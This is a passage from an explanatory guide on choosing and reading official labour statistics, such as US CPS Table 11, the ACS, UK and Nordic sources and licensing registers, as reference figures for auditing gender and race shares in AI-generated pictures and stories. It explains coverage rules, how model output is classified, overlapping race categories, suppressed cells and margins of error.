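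Figures for 2025 need extra care in both surveys. The Bureau of Labor Statistics collected no data in October 2025 because of the federal government shutdown, so its 2025 averages, including the 25.9% for surgeons, cover 11 months. According to the notes to its *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*, these averages are not strictly comparable with those for other years. The Census Bureau's *Sample Size* reports that the American Community Survey was suspended in October and November, which made the 2025 sample smaller. The Census Bureau also changed the survey's labour force content for that year.

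Publication was also late. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred the Census Bureau from using "noise infusion", which means making small random changes to figures so that nobody can work out an individual's answers. In September the Census Project (2026), a coalition of organizations that use the data, wrote that the order had directly caused an indefinite delay. The Census Bureau (2026) then set the release for 29 October.

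Researchers in the UK can use the Annual Population Survey or Census 2021. The survey combines Labour Force Survey interviews with interviews from additional households, and produces estimates for rolling twelve-month periods. The census covered everyone living in England and Wales, which makes it far better for small occupations. But it took place in March 2021, during a pandemic lockdown, when many restaurant, hotel and shop workers were on furlough.

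Statistics offices in the Nordic countries can often count workers by occupation without interviewing them. They use personal identity numbers to link population, tax and employer records, which lets them cover nearly every registered worker each year with no sampling error. The counts can still contain other errors, because an employer may report an outdated job code, self-employed people have no employer to report one, and undeclared work doesn't appear in the records.

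A professional licensing register covers one occupation in depth. The General Medical Council's register of British doctors identifies specialists, so researchers can separate surgeons from family doctors. But it lists people who may practise, whether or not they do. A surgeon who has stopped operating or moved abroad can stay on it, and a surgeon in training is missing from the list of specialists.

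Employer surveys have very large samples and detailed job codes but often no information on sex. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics program provides employment and pay for about 830 occupations, but not the share of workers who are women. The agency's monthly payroll survey counts nonfarm wage and salary jobs rather than people, so someone with two such jobs appears twice.

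| Source | People covered | Size | New figures | Occupational detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey (US) | Civilians aged 16 and over, outside institutions | 60,000 eligible households a month | Yearly for detailed occupations | Several hundred occupations |
| American Community Survey (US) | All residents, including group quarters | About 3.5 million addresses a year | Yearly | 569 categories, many merged in standard tables |
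| Annual Population Survey (UK) | Mainly people in private households | Labour Force Survey sample plus extra households | Rolling 12-month periods | Several hundred occupations |
| Census 2021 (England and Wales) | All usual residents | Everyone | Every ten years | About 400 categories |
| Nordic registers | Residents with declared work | Nearly everyone registered | Usually yearly | About 400 categories, weaker for the self-employed |
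| Licensing registers | People allowed to practise | Every licence holder | Continuous | One profession, sometimes by specialty |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (US) | Employees of nonfarm businesses and public bodies | About 1.1 million workplaces over three years | Yearly | About 830 occupations, without sex |

### Who counts as employed

None of these sources covers everyone who does a job. Leaving a group out changes the female share only if the group is reasonably large and has a different mix of women and men. Let *w* be the fraction of all the people doing a job whom the source misses. Let *f*₁ be women's share of the people it includes and *f*₂ women's share of those it misses. Then:

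published share − full share = *w* × (*f*₁ − *f*₂)

Suppose a source misses 20% of farm workers, and women are 30% of the farm workers it includes but 80% of those it misses. The published table would show women as 30% of farm workers when the true share was 40%, an error of 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.8) = −0.10.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)* gives the rules for who counts as working in the American reference figures. Most other countries have similar rules with different thresholds.

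The bureau includes only people aged 16 and over, with no upper limit. Until 1967 the lower limit was 14, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Household Data* (2006). The present rule leaves out 14-year-old babysitters, who are probably mostly girls, and so slightly lowers women's share of childcare workers. It also leaves out children who work on farms, which is more likely to raise women's share of farm workers.

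Whether a person counts as employed depends on what they did in one particular week, normally the one that includes the 12th of the month. Someone who picks fruit only in September counts as a farm worker in September but not in March. A yearly average evens out these seasonal changes, but a census held in March will include few fruit pickers or summer lifeguards.

People who were temporarily away from their jobs that week still count as working. This includes a teacher on summer break who has a definite arrangement to return and a nurse on maternity leave whose employer is holding her job, but not a nurse who resigned when her child was born. Counting absent workers makes women's share of nurses and teachers higher than it would be if the bureau included only those at work.

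An hour of paid work in the week is enough to count as working. Someone who works one hour therefore counts the same as someone who works 60, which matters for any job in which women and men work different hours. Suppose 60 women work as bakers for 20 hours a week each, and 40 men for 40 hours each. Women are 60% of the bakers but work only 1,200 of the 2,800 hours, or 43%. A customer who came in at random times would see a man at work more often than a woman. The official share measures how many bakers are women, but a picture of a baker at work might equally well be compared with women's share of the hours.

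Self-employed people count as working under the same one-hour rule, even if they made a loss or spent the hour setting up a business that hasn't opened yet. The rule matters most in jobs such as hairdressing, carpentry, taxi driving, farming and looking after children at home. Sources that cover only employees leave these people out, and the formula gives the direction of the error. If self-employed carpenters are even more likely to be men than carpenters on a payroll, leaving them out makes women's share look higher than it is.

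Dropping the "self-employed" column from the American survey can leave some self-employed people in the data. Most tables list people who have incorporated their business as wage and salary workers, because in law their own company employs them. A dentist with an incorporated practice, for example, would still be included.

Unpaid work in a family business counts as employment only if the person worked at least 15 hours in the week, is related to the owner and lives in the same household. A farmer who sold eggs for one hour is therefore employed, but his wife, who fed the hens for 14 hours without pay, is not. If they told the interviewer they ran the farm together, both could count as self-employed, and she would need only one hour. The 15-hour threshold lowers women's recorded share of farmers, shopkeepers and restaurant workers wherever wives and daughters do most of the unpaid work.

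The bureau, like the American Community Survey, assigns each person to a single occupation, the job with the most usual hours. This barely affects the count of accountants, but it leaves many people out of occupations that are often done on the side, such as acting, music, coaching and fitness teaching. The bureau counts an actor who spends most of the week waiting tables as a waiter, and a schoolteacher who also gives yoga classes only as a teacher. If women make up a larger share of the people who give yoga classes as a second job than of those who do it full time, the reference figure for women's share of fitness instructors is too low. The published table doesn't include the data needed to check this.

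The survey also excludes people on active duty in the armed forces and people who live in prisons or nursing homes. It therefore has no female share for "soldier", a common prompt, and its figures for pilots and mechanics leave out those in the military. Most pilots and mechanics are men in both the military and civilian workforces, so the omission raises the published share of women if women are rarer in the military jobs and lowers it if they are more common there. Prisoners who cook or do laundry are also mostly men, but there are too few of them to change the national figure for cooks by much.

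Volunteering, unpaid internships and housework do not count as employment. Many American firefighters are volunteers, so the official share covers only the paid ones. A prompt for "a person cleaning the kitchen" has no reference figure unless the researcher decides that it means a paid cleaner. The survey includes immigrants without legal status, which matters for domestic cleaners and farm labourers. Interviewers do not ask non-citizens whether they may legally live and work in the country. A register based on official permits would miss many of these immigrants.

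### Farming for the family's own use

In farming, countries differ most in how they count people who grow food for their own families. Under the 1982 international standard, a person who grew crops mainly for the household could count as employed if the crops were an important part of what the household consumed. In 2013, the International Labour Organization's International Conference of Labour Statisticians adopted a new standard that limits employment to work for pay or profit and creates a separate category for producing goods or services for one's own use.

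The statisticians still class subsistence farming as work. They wanted countries to measure it and other unpaid work, such as cooking, childcare and volunteering, alongside employment so that this work would be easier to see. But researchers normally get the female share of "farmers" from employment tables, which no longer include subsistence farmers in countries that follow the new standard.

The change in standard can greatly alter women's share of farmers. In a hypothetical district, 40 people grow crops mainly to sell, 10 of them women, and 60 grow crops mainly to eat, 40 of them women. Under the older standard, women could be 50 of 100 farmers. Under the new one, which counts only those who grow crops mainly to sell, they are 10 of 40, or 25%. Where men do most of the subsistence farming, women's share would rise instead. Families that sell part of their harvest are hard to classify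 because the classification depends on what they say they intended to do with most of it.

The American definition already required pay or profit, so the change has little effect on the usual reference figures. It does affect comparisons between countries, or within one country over time, because governments have adopted the standard at different dates and some have not fully adopted it. A sudden fall in women's share of farmers may simply reflect the change in definition. The American 15-hour threshold for family helpers is a separate departure from the international standard, which applies the one-hour rule to them as well.

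A prompt for "a farmer in Malawi" doesn't specify whether the farmer sells the crop. The researcher can either make the prompt more specific ("a farmer who sells maize at the market") or report the gap under both definitions.

### How the question changes the answer

Even under a fixed definition, the number of women counted in a job depends on how interviewers ask about it. For example, from 1985 to 1993 the US Current Population Survey counted between 637,000 and 687,000 women working in agriculture each year. In 1994 it counted 855,000, a rise of 34%, and the number stayed above 820,000 for the rest of the decade. The number of men rose by only 3% in 1994, so women's share of agricultural employment went from 20.4% to 25.1%.

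The number of women counted as working in farming rose by a third while the number of men barely changed, probably because new survey questions picked up farm work that women had been doing all along. The bureau introduced a completely new questionnaire and computer-assisted interviewing in January 1994. It also adopted new population totals at the same time, but those could hardly have raised the count of women so much without also raising the count of men.

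In 2025 women made up 29% of agricultural employment. That figure covers the whole industry, including bookkeepers and truck drivers who work for farms, so it should not be used as the reference figure for pictures of farmers.

The American case has no control group. Bardasi, Beegle and colleagues ran a randomized experiment in Tanzania, reported in *Do Labor Statistics Depend on How and to Whom the Questions Are Asked?* (2011). They assigned households to four versions of an employment survey. Some households got a short set of questions, and others got a detailed set that first asked separately about different kinds of work, such as paid jobs, farming and running a business. In each group, some people answered for themselves, and another household member answered for the rest.

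The short version at first counted too many people as employed, because many gave housework as their job. Once the researchers stopped counting those people as employed, as the international definition required, the short version recorded a lower employment rate for women than the detailed one. A woman who helps on the family plot may not think of it when an interviewer asks only whether she works.

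Proxy answers, in which one person reports on another, made no detectable difference to women's recorded participation but substantially lowered men's recorded employment, mostly because the proxies left out farm work. The effect was weaker when the proxy was the man's wife or had some schooling. So in this setting, a short questionnaire would have made the workforce look more male, and proxy answers would have made it look more female. The experiment took place in one country where family farming is common, and either effect could be much larger or smaller among American office workers.

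Proxy answers are routine in the Current Population Survey, in which interviewers ask a respondent about everyone in the household aged 16 and over. The respondent may know that a sister works at a hospital but not whether she is a nurse or a nursing assistant. If the respondent guesses wrong, she is counted in the wrong occupation, but the total number of employed women is still correct.

The method may soon change again, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau want to let households answer online. They worry that people will respond differently without an interviewer, so they have proposed a parallel survey of 45,000 households a month for about 18 months to detect such differences before online answers enter the official figures. The comparison would focus mainly on unemployment and labor force participation rates. Small shifts in who reports which occupation would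 be much harder to detect, even with a sample of that size.

### Informal and home-based work

Informal workers work outside registered businesses or without the contracts and social insurance that come with a formal job. Employer surveys and registers miss most of them. Household surveys include them in principle, because interviewers ask about work whether or not it is formal, but these surveys can still miss women who work at home.

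A woman in India who rolls bidis (thin cigarettes) for a contractor who pays by the piece is employed under every definition above, because she works for pay. But she rolls them between household tasks, no company has her on its payroll, and a relative who answers on her behalf may describe her as a housewife. Women who sew shirts at home, tend the family's animals or help in a shop can be missed in similar ways. When this happens, the published female share is too low in the jobs that women combine with housework.

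India's main source is the Periodic Labour Force Survey, which the National Statistics Office began in 2017. The survey defines a worker in two ways. For "usual status", interviewers ask about the past 365 days, and a person who spent most of the year on housework still counts as a worker if she worked for at least 30 days. For "current weekly status", an hour of work on any of the past seven days is enough. A woman who helps with the harvest for six weeks is a worker all year under the first definition but only at harvest time under the second, so the same survey can give two different figures for the share of farm labourers who are women.

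Both measures include unpaid helpers on a family farm or in a family business, without the American 15-hour minimum. They also include people who grow crops for their own household, whom the 2013 standard would not count as employed. In these respects, India's rules count more of women's work than the American ones do. But the count still depends on what the person at the door regards as work. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) found that Indians' perceptions of who does a job closely followed the survey in formal occupations but not in informal ones. They attribute the mismatch in informal occupations to under-counting.

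The office redesigned the survey in January 2025. It raised the yearly sample from about 102,000 households to about 272,000 and began to publish monthly results, which use the weekly definition. Interviewers now visit each household in four consecutive months in both towns and villages; previously they made repeat visits only in towns. The new design gives more precise figures, particularly for smaller groups, and more chances to catch seasonal work. It does much less to count women like the bidi roller whose family calls her a housewife, because the additional families will mostly answer the same question the same way. Anyone comparing female shares from before and after the redesign should also check that both use the same definition of a worker.

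### Which source for which purpose

A sensible rule is to choose the source that counts the workers the model is supposed to depict, then consider sample size. A larger sample reduces random error but not the error in the formula above, which depends only on who is missing and how many of them are women. For example, if a very large employer survey omitted half of all hairdressers, its figure would be precise only for the half it included.

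The Current Population Survey is a reasonable first choice for a general comparison of pictures with the present American workforce. Its definitions are clear, its interviewers ask more about employment, and most earlier studies used it, which makes results easier to compare. The American Community Survey is better for small occupations, single states and invented survey respondents, who have to match the workforce on age and region as well as sex. Census 2021 has the same advantages for England and Wales, as long as the age of its data and the lockdown during which it was taken do not matter much for the job in question.

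For surgeons, pilots or lawyers, a licensing register may match what the prompt describes better than any survey, particularly if it shows who is still practising. For employees in the Nordic countries, few sources are better than those countries' registers. For farming, street trading and work at home, the researcher needs a household survey with detailed questions about each kind of work, and should check whether it counts family helpers and people who grow food for their own household as working.

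When two equally defensible sources give different shares, the researcher can calculate the gap with each. For example, one source might put women at 26% of surgeons and the other at 22%. If women are 8% of the generated surgeons, the pictures show too few women by either figure. If women are 24%, the pictures show too few by the first figure and too many by the second, so reporting only one result would be misleading.

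## Match the survey's gender and race categories to those read from model output

Even when a survey covers the right group of surgeons, it can record gender differently from an audit of model output. The Current Population Survey counts a surgeon as a woman if she, or someone who lives with her, reported that she is one. A generated surgeon can't report a gender, so the researcher records what a viewer or a program infers from a face, a name or a pronoun.

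Reported and perceived gender agree for most people, but a stranger may mistake a woman in a surgical cap and mask for a man. If strangers labelled photographs of every working surgeon in the United States, the share labelled as women would probably not be exactly the reported 25.9%. That share would be the fairest comparison for generated pictures, but no statistics office collects it, so researchers use the reported share.

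Mistakes are also harder to define for generated faces. If a classifier mislabels a photograph of a real surgeon, the surgeon can correct it. A generated face doesn't depict a real person, so the right label can only be the one most viewers would choose or the gender specified in the prompt.

### Reading gender from pictures and text

Human raters can check one another, as the three per picture did in the image-search study, but they can also agree and be wrong. All three may assume that a figure in a hard hat is a man. A rater who knows that the prompt was "firefighter" may also use the stereotype to label an unclear figure, so the audit partly measures the rater's expectations. Hiding the prompt helps, although background details such as a fire engine can still reveal the occupation.

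Image classifiers are cheaper and apply the same rule to every picture, but they can be much less accurate for some groups than for others. When Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial classifiers in 2018, the worst one misgendered about a third of darker-skinned women, while none misgendered more than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Those versions are long out of date, so their error rates shouldn't be applied to current classifiers, but the imbalance is still a reason to check error rates separately by gender and skin tone.

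With text, researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by asking the model to state a gender. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, had four language models fill in seven fields, including gender, for more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 American occupations, so they could count the answers directly. But this shows only what a model does when it has to name a gender, and the same model might choose differently when it tells a story.

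Researchers increasingly use a second language model to identify characters' gender in generated stories. For *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had versions of OLMo 3, an open language model, write short narratives about workers. Another model then labelled each main character "male", "female" or "none" from names, titles and pronouns. To check the labels, the researchers ran the same procedure on 9,600 narratives whose prompts had stated the character's gender. The label matched the prompt in 90.5% of them, was the opposite gender in 5.5% and was "none" in 4.0%. Some mismatches may have occurred because OLMo's narrative did not follow the gender in the prompt. Counting pronouns would have been simpler, but it would not have worked for the 15.9% of narratives that were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns.

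A similar check works for pictures. The researcher asks the generator for 100 "female surgeons" and 100 "male surgeons", and counts how many the classifier or the raters label wrongly. This will probably underestimate the error rate a little, because a generator asked for a woman may draw a more conventionally feminine one than it would if the prompt didn't specify gender.

### How a 5% error changes the female share

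Errors in the two directions cancel out only when women and men are equally common. Let *p* be the true female share of the output and *e* the chance that a woman is labelled as a man or a man as a woman. Then:

measured share = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *p* + *e*(1 − 2*p*)

With *e* at 5%, the measured share moves towards 50%, and it moves furthest in the most segregated jobs:

| Output | True female share | Measured female share | Change |
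|---|---|---|---|
| No women at all | 0% | 5.0% | +5.0 points |
| Matches American carpenters | 3.1% | 7.8% | +4.7 points |
| Matches American surgeons | 25.9% | 28.3% | +2.4 points |
| Equal numbers | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Matches American receptionists | 89.6% | 85.6% | −4.0 points |
| Only women | 100% | 95.0% | −5.0 points |

A generator that never drew a female carpenter would therefore seem to draw 5% of carpenters as women. Because the official figure is 3.1%, an auditor would conclude that women were slightly overrepresented. A generator that drew only female receptionists would seem to overstate women's share of the job by 5.4 percentage points, when the actual overstatement was 10.4.

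A researcher who has measured the error rate can undo its average effect:

*p* = (measured share − *e*) ÷ (1 − 2*e*)

If a classifier with a 5% error rate labels 8 of 100 pictured surgeons as women, the corrected share is (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ 0.90, or about 3.3%, and the gap from the official figure grows from −17.9 to −22.6 points. The correction depends on an accurate error rate. If the classifier had labeled 3 as women, the formula would give a negative share, which would mean that the count was low by chance or that the error rate for those pictures was below 5%.

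Unequal error rates also distort estimates in the middle of the range. Suppose a classifier labels 10% of women as men but only 2% of men as women. If half the people pictured are women, it labels 46% of them all as women, so a balanced set of pictures appears to underrepresent women by four percentage points.

Gadhia and colleagues reported that, compared with the American workforce, the models chose women too often in all but the most male-dominated jobs. Labelling errors push measured shares towards 50%, so they could produce a surplus of a few points in a mostly male job. In a mostly female job they would hide part of a surplus, so a surplus measured there is more convincing.

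### What the official questions ask

Audits usually use two genders because the reference figures do. Gadhia and colleagues give this as their reason for coding gender as male or female, and van der Linden and colleagues restricted their comparison to women and men because the American table has no other category. However, the meaning of the two categories depends on the country.

Canada's 2021 census was its first to ask about gender as well as sex at birth. According to Statistics Canada's *Content changes for the 2026 Census of Population* (2025), the 2026 form puts the gender question before the one on sex at birth. It also replaces "male" and "female" with "man" and "woman" for people aged 15 and over, because respondents had objected to biological terms in a question about gender. People can also write in another answer. Statistics Canada uses gender by default in its statistics, so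 its female share is based on gender, unlike the American figure, which is based on sex.

In many of its tables, Statistics Canada divides non-binary people between two categories, "men+" and "women+", to protect their privacy. Researchers therefore can't get the non-binary share from those tables, even though the census asked about gender. Only one household in four received the long form, which contains the employment questions. Occupation figures from the May 2026 census aren't available yet, and those from the 2021 census took about a year and a half to appear.

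England and Wales kept a two-category question on sex in Census 2021 and added a voluntary question for people aged 16 and over, which asked whether the gender they identified with was the same as their sex registered at birth. About 262,000 people, or 0.5%, answered no. Critics noticed that the proportion answering no was unexpectedly high among people who spoke little English, some of whom had probably misunderstood the question. In September 2024, at the request of the Office for National Statistics, the gender identity estimates changed from accredited official statistics to "official statistics in development". This doesn't affect the female share of an occupation, which comes from the question on sex, but it means the estimates are not a settled reference figure for transgender workers.

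In the United States, an executive order of 20 January 2025 directed federal agencies to recognize two sexes, to offer only "male" and "female" on forms that ask for sex, and not to ask about gender identity. Agencies then removed gender identity questions from several surveys. The usual reference figures hardly changed, because the Current Population Survey and the American Community Survey already recorded sex in two categories. But the order made it much less likely that either survey would soon include a figure for non-binary or transgender workers. In late 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics was still publishing occupation figures for men and women only.

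Australia's government, by contrast, decided in 2024 to add questions on gender and sexual orientation, for people aged 16 and over, to the August 2026 census. The main results are due in 2027, so researchers had no occupation figures from it in late 2026 either.

These differences barely affect the female share. Brehaut (2026) reports in *Older, 70% white, plunging fertility and lost faith* that 0.33% of people aged 15 and over in Canada's 2021 census were transgender or non-binary. Even if all of them moved from one category to the other, women's share of that population would change by no more than a third of a percentage point. The effect could be larger in a small occupation with many young workers. The main drawback of using only two categories is that evaluators can't tell whether a model shows non-binary people too rarely, too often or not at all.

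### Output that is neither clearly female nor clearly male

Suppose a generator produces 100 pictures of surgeons, of which 20 show a woman, 60 show a man and 20 show someone whose cap and mask hide too much to tell. The female share depends on what the researcher does with those 20:

| Treatment of the 20 unclear pictures | Female share | Gap from 25.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 25.0% | −0.9 points |
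| Report them separately | 20% women, 60% men, 20% unclear | between −5.9 and +14.1 points |
| Count each as half a woman and half a man | 30.0% | +4.1 points |

Excluding the unclear pictures assumes that they would split between women and men as the clear ones do. That is reasonable if surgical masks obscure the gender of women and men equally often, but less so if viewers recognize a woman only when she has long hair or make-up, because many of the excluded figures would then be women with neither.

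Counting unclear figures as neutral pulls the result towards 50%, as classification errors do. If a generator drew 80 male carpenters, 20 unclear ones and no women, the female share would come out at 10%, more than three times the official figure. This method suits a normative test that treats a figure of no particular gender as a success, but official statistics have no matching category.

Separate reporting is the safest choice because readers can work out the other two results from it. The range in the table comes from assuming first that none of the unclear surgeons are women, and then that all of them are. If the reference figure lies outside the range, the direction of the gap doesn't depend on how the unclear pictures are classified. Researchers can also adopt a fourth treatment by accident. If they divide the 20 women by all 100 pictures, they get 20%, but they have counted every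 masked surgeon as a man.

Researchers should report clearly non-binary characters on their own line, without calculating a gap, because there is no reference figure to subtract. If a story describes a baker as non-binary, the baker's gender is clear, and counting the baker as half a woman would misdescribe the text. A singular "they" is less certain, since writers also use it for people whose gender they don't know. If the female share leaves out non-binary characters, the report should give their number.

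Pictures that show no person, such as a machine returned for "dishwasher", have no gender to classify and should be excluded when calculating the female share. Their number is still worth reporting, because if half the results show machines, the percentage describes only half of what the user saw.

### Race categories that overlap

American tables treat race and Hispanic ethnicity as separate characteristics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Race and Hispanic or Latino Ethnicity* explains that Hispanic people may be of any race, and that most of the bureau's publications count them both in the White, Black or Asian group and in a Hispanic group. People who report two or more races are in none of the three race groups.

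In the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2025, 75.5% of workers outside agriculture were White, 12.9% Black, 7.6% Asian and 19.9% Hispanic. These shares add up to 115.9%, so at least 15.9% of the workers must be counted in two of the groups.

A model that gives each person one label can't reproduce such a table. Suppose a model matched this workforce exactly but labelled every Hispanic worker only as "Hispanic". If every worker counted in two groups was both White and Hispanic, White people would be about 60% of the model's output, and an audit would report a gap of about −16 points. The whole gap would come from the official table counting those workers in both groups while the model counted them only as Hispanic.

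Van der Linden and colleagues let the models give a profile multiple labels, but fewer than 1% of profiles had more than one. Part of the 31-point average shortfall they found for White workers must therefore come from overlap between the official categories, whose shares add up to about 133% for cooks. In the main text, they describe the lack of multiple labels as a near-complete erasure of mixed-race identity, but they explain in the appendix that the official overlap consists largely of Hispanic workers who also report a race. The overlap can't include people recorded as both Black and White, because the bureau leaves them out of both groups.

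A researcher can avoid the problem by asking the model separate questions about race and Hispanic origin, as in the survey, or by using reference figures that count each person only once, with categories such as "White, not Hispanic". Pictures are harder to categorize because a viewer can't see Hispanic origin. A viewer might label a Hispanic surgeon as White, and the audit would then count too few Hispanic surgeons even if the generator had depicted the right number.

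Official race shares can also change without much change in the workforce. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status*, White workers fell from 75.7% of the employed in the third quarter of 2025 to 73.1% a year later. Between those dates the bureau adopted new population totals, which it said had fewer White and Black people and substantially more Asian and multiracial people, so at least part of the fall comes from the revision. Women's share of employment moved much less, from 46.8% to 47.4%.

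The survey's categories may also change. In March 2024 the US government adopted a standard that combines the race and ethnicity questions and adds a Middle Eastern or North African category, but gave agencies several years to comply. The bureau's tables for the third quarter of 2026 still used the older groups.

### Black women in each occupation

The usual American table lists women, White, Black, Asian and Hispanic workers in separate columns for each detailed occupation. It has no column for Black women, and their share can't be calculated from the other columns. If the workers in an occupation are 50% women and 20% Black, Black women could make up anywhere from 0% to 20% of them.

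Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, ran into this gap in an early study of GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI. They had it complete sentences of the form "The Black woman works as a ..." 7,000 times for each of eight groups, made up of women and men in four ethnic categories. Because the prompt stated the person's gender and ethnicity, nobody had to read them from the output. But each group supplied an eighth of the sentences, which is not its share of the workforce, so the researchers rescaled the results by a weight:

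weight = (share of that gender in the workforce × share of that ethnic group) ÷ 0.125

For Black women this was 0.470 × 0.123 ÷ 0.125, or about 0.46. The multiplication is correct only if women are the same share of every ethnic group, which Kirk and colleagues assumed because they had no table that combined gender and ethnicity. They also used the overlapping official categories, so their eight groups total 114% of the workforce.

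The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes race by sex for broad occupation groups, and its figures show that gender and race are not independent. In 2024, women were 47.1% of all workers, but 51.8% of Black workers and 43.7% of Hispanic workers. The differences can be greater within a type of work. In management, business and finance, women were about 55% of Black workers and 44% of White workers. Multiplying the separate gender and race shares for that occupation group would put Black women at about 4.4% of its workers, but the table implies about 5.3%.

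The assumption also limits what the study can show. Kirk and colleagues found that GPT-2's results for women as a whole followed the official shares fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.63 across occupations, and that comparison needs no assumption about race. They reported similar agreement for groups such as Black women, but they had calculated the ground truth for those groups from the separate shares of women and Black people in each job. A model that had learned those two shares, and nothing about how they combine, would have matched it perfectly.

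Better official tables exist, although they are old. The Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions on Equal Employment Opportunity Tabulation* describes tables made for the agencies that enforce employment discrimination law. They cross sex with seven non-overlapping race and ethnicity categories for 236 occupations. The data come from the American Community Survey for 2014 to 2018, and the bureau publishes a new edition only about every ten years. In August 2026 it still listed the 2014 to 2018 edition as current.

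For newer figures, the researcher can use microdata, the anonymized records of individual survey respondents. Each record gives a person's sex, race, Hispanic origin and occupation, together with a weight, which is the number of people that the respondent represents. The calculation for nurses would be:

Black women's share = total weight of the Black women who are nurses ÷ total weight of all nurses

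The researcher has to decide whether "Black" includes Black Hispanic women and women who report more than one race, and apply the same rule to the model's output. The number of respondents also limits the comparison. If Black women are 6% of an occupation with 20 respondents a month in the Current Population Survey, only about one respondent a month will be a Black woman. To get a usable figure, the researcher would need several years of records or the larger American Community Survey.

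Microdata can only combine characteristics that a survey asks about. Kirk and colleagues also prompted GPT-2 with religions, sexualities and political affiliations, but had no detailed official figures by occupation to compare with the results. Canada may eventually have such figures for sexual orientation, because its 2026 census included a new question about it, according to Statistics Canada's *Technical Reports on Changes for the 2026 Census*.

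## Read the published percentages with their errors and gaps

The 25.9% for surgeons comes from Table 11 of the Current Population Survey's yearly averages, the table that AI audits cite most often. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives every percentage to one decimal place without a margin of error, whether it comes from thousands of interviews or a few dozen.

### Dashes and zeros

In the 2025 table, the bureau gives a total but no percentages for any occupation with fewer than 50,000 workers. These occupations include actors (an estimated 43,000), fashion designers (44,000) and optometrists (48,000), as well as economists, radiologists, dancers, athletes, telemarketers, physicists, nurse midwives and survey researchers.

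A dash means the share is unknown, so a program that converts dashes to zeros would wrongly record every actor as a man. Dropping the dashed rows is safer, but it skews an audit towards large occupations and away from many of the specialised and artistic jobs that people like to ask image generators to depict.

The cutoff is also somewhat arbitrary. The table gives a female share for dispensing opticians (73.6%), who number 50,000, but not for floral designers, who number 49,000. These totals are estimates, and by the bureau's older method for calculating errors, a total of 49,000 could easily be off by 16,000 in either direction. An occupation's percentage can therefore appear one year and disappear the next without any real change in the occupation's size. *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (Bureau of Labor Statistics,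 2018) sets a lower threshold in its general guidance, 35,000 for yearly averages. Under that rule, actors, fashion designers and optometrists would have had percentages.

Occupations above the threshold can have strange figures too. The table shows 0.0% women among 121,000 brickmasons, blockmasons and stonemasons, and 100.0% among 113,000 skincare specialists. Some women in the United States do work as masons, and some men as skincare specialists, but the 2025 survey sample evidently included none of them.

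Each respondent represents about 3,500 people, so the survey reaches about 35 masons in a typical month. Because households are interviewed repeatedly, a whole year covers only about 3.4 times as many households as one month, or roughly 120 masons. One female mason interviewed in just one month would have added about 320 people to the yearly average, enough to raise women's share to 0.3%. A figure of 0.0% therefore almost certainly means interviewers met no female masons.

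A published figure of 0.0% women among masons is weak evidence that there are none. If women were 2.5% of masons, or about 3,000 people, a random sample of 120 would still miss all of them about one time in twenty. By the same reasoning, nearly 3% of skincare specialists could be men. Cement masons are also listed as 0.0% women, but there are only 51,000 of them, so the true share could be as high as 6%. If an image generator produces two women in 100 pictures of bricklayers, the table doesn't show that this is too many.

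### The margin of error for surgeons and nurses

For occupations with both women and men in the sample, the bureau provides a formula for the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the survey drew a different sample. The 2018 guidance gives this version for a percentage averaged over a year:

standard error = *f* × √[ (*α* + *βy*) ÷ *y* × *p*(100 − *p*) ]

- *p* is the percentage, such as 25.9.
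- *y* is the number of people it is a percentage of, here everyone in the occupation. It has to be the full number. The table counts in thousands, so the 73 in the surgeons' row becomes 73,000. Someone who enters 73 will get a standard error of well over 100 percentage points.
- *α* and *β* are parameters that the bureau estimates for each type of statistic. They reflect the size of the sample and the way the survey selects households. For a female share, the guidance calls for the parameters of the group in the numerator, employed women.
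- *f* converts the error of a monthly figure into the error of a yearly average.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics keeps *α* and *β* in a separate spreadsheet, last updated in October 2023, according to its *Reliability of Current Population Survey estimates*. The spreadsheet covers the tables in the monthly jobs report. McIllece (2019), in *Expanding Variance Function Coverage in the Current Population Survey*, noted that coverage beyond that report was limited, so anyone working with detailed occupations has to use parameters from a broader group.

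Borrowed parameters can produce unusable results. The 2018 guidance works through an example for part-time workers, with *α* at −1,636.59 and *β* at 0.00002042. These values give a sensible answer for a workforce of 156 million. For 73,000 surgeons, however, *α* + *βy* is about −1,635, and the formula requires the square root of a negative number.

An older version of the formula avoids this problem by using one parameter, *b*, in place of *α* + *βy*. In technical notes from 2006, the Bureau of Labor Statistics set *b* at 2,782.44 for employed women and *f* at 0.66 for yearly averages. If the twelve months were independent samples, *f* would be about 0.29. It is higher mostly because of the repeat interviews.

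For surgeons, the calculation is:

0.66 × √[ 2,782.44 ÷ 73,000 × 25.9 × 74.1 ] ≈ 5.6 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which for surgeons gives 14.8% to 37.0%. If the bureau could repeat the survey many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true share. The bureau usually uses 90% intervals, which extend 1.645 standard errors on either side and give 16.6% to 35.2%.

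For 3,528,000 registered nurses, 87.3% of them women, the same calculation is:

0.66 × √[ 2,782.44 ÷ 3,528,000 × 87.3 × 12.7 ] ≈ 0.6 percentage points

The 95% interval for nurses is 86.1% to 88.5%. The interval for surgeons is about nine times as wide, mainly because there are 48 times as many nurses as surgeons.

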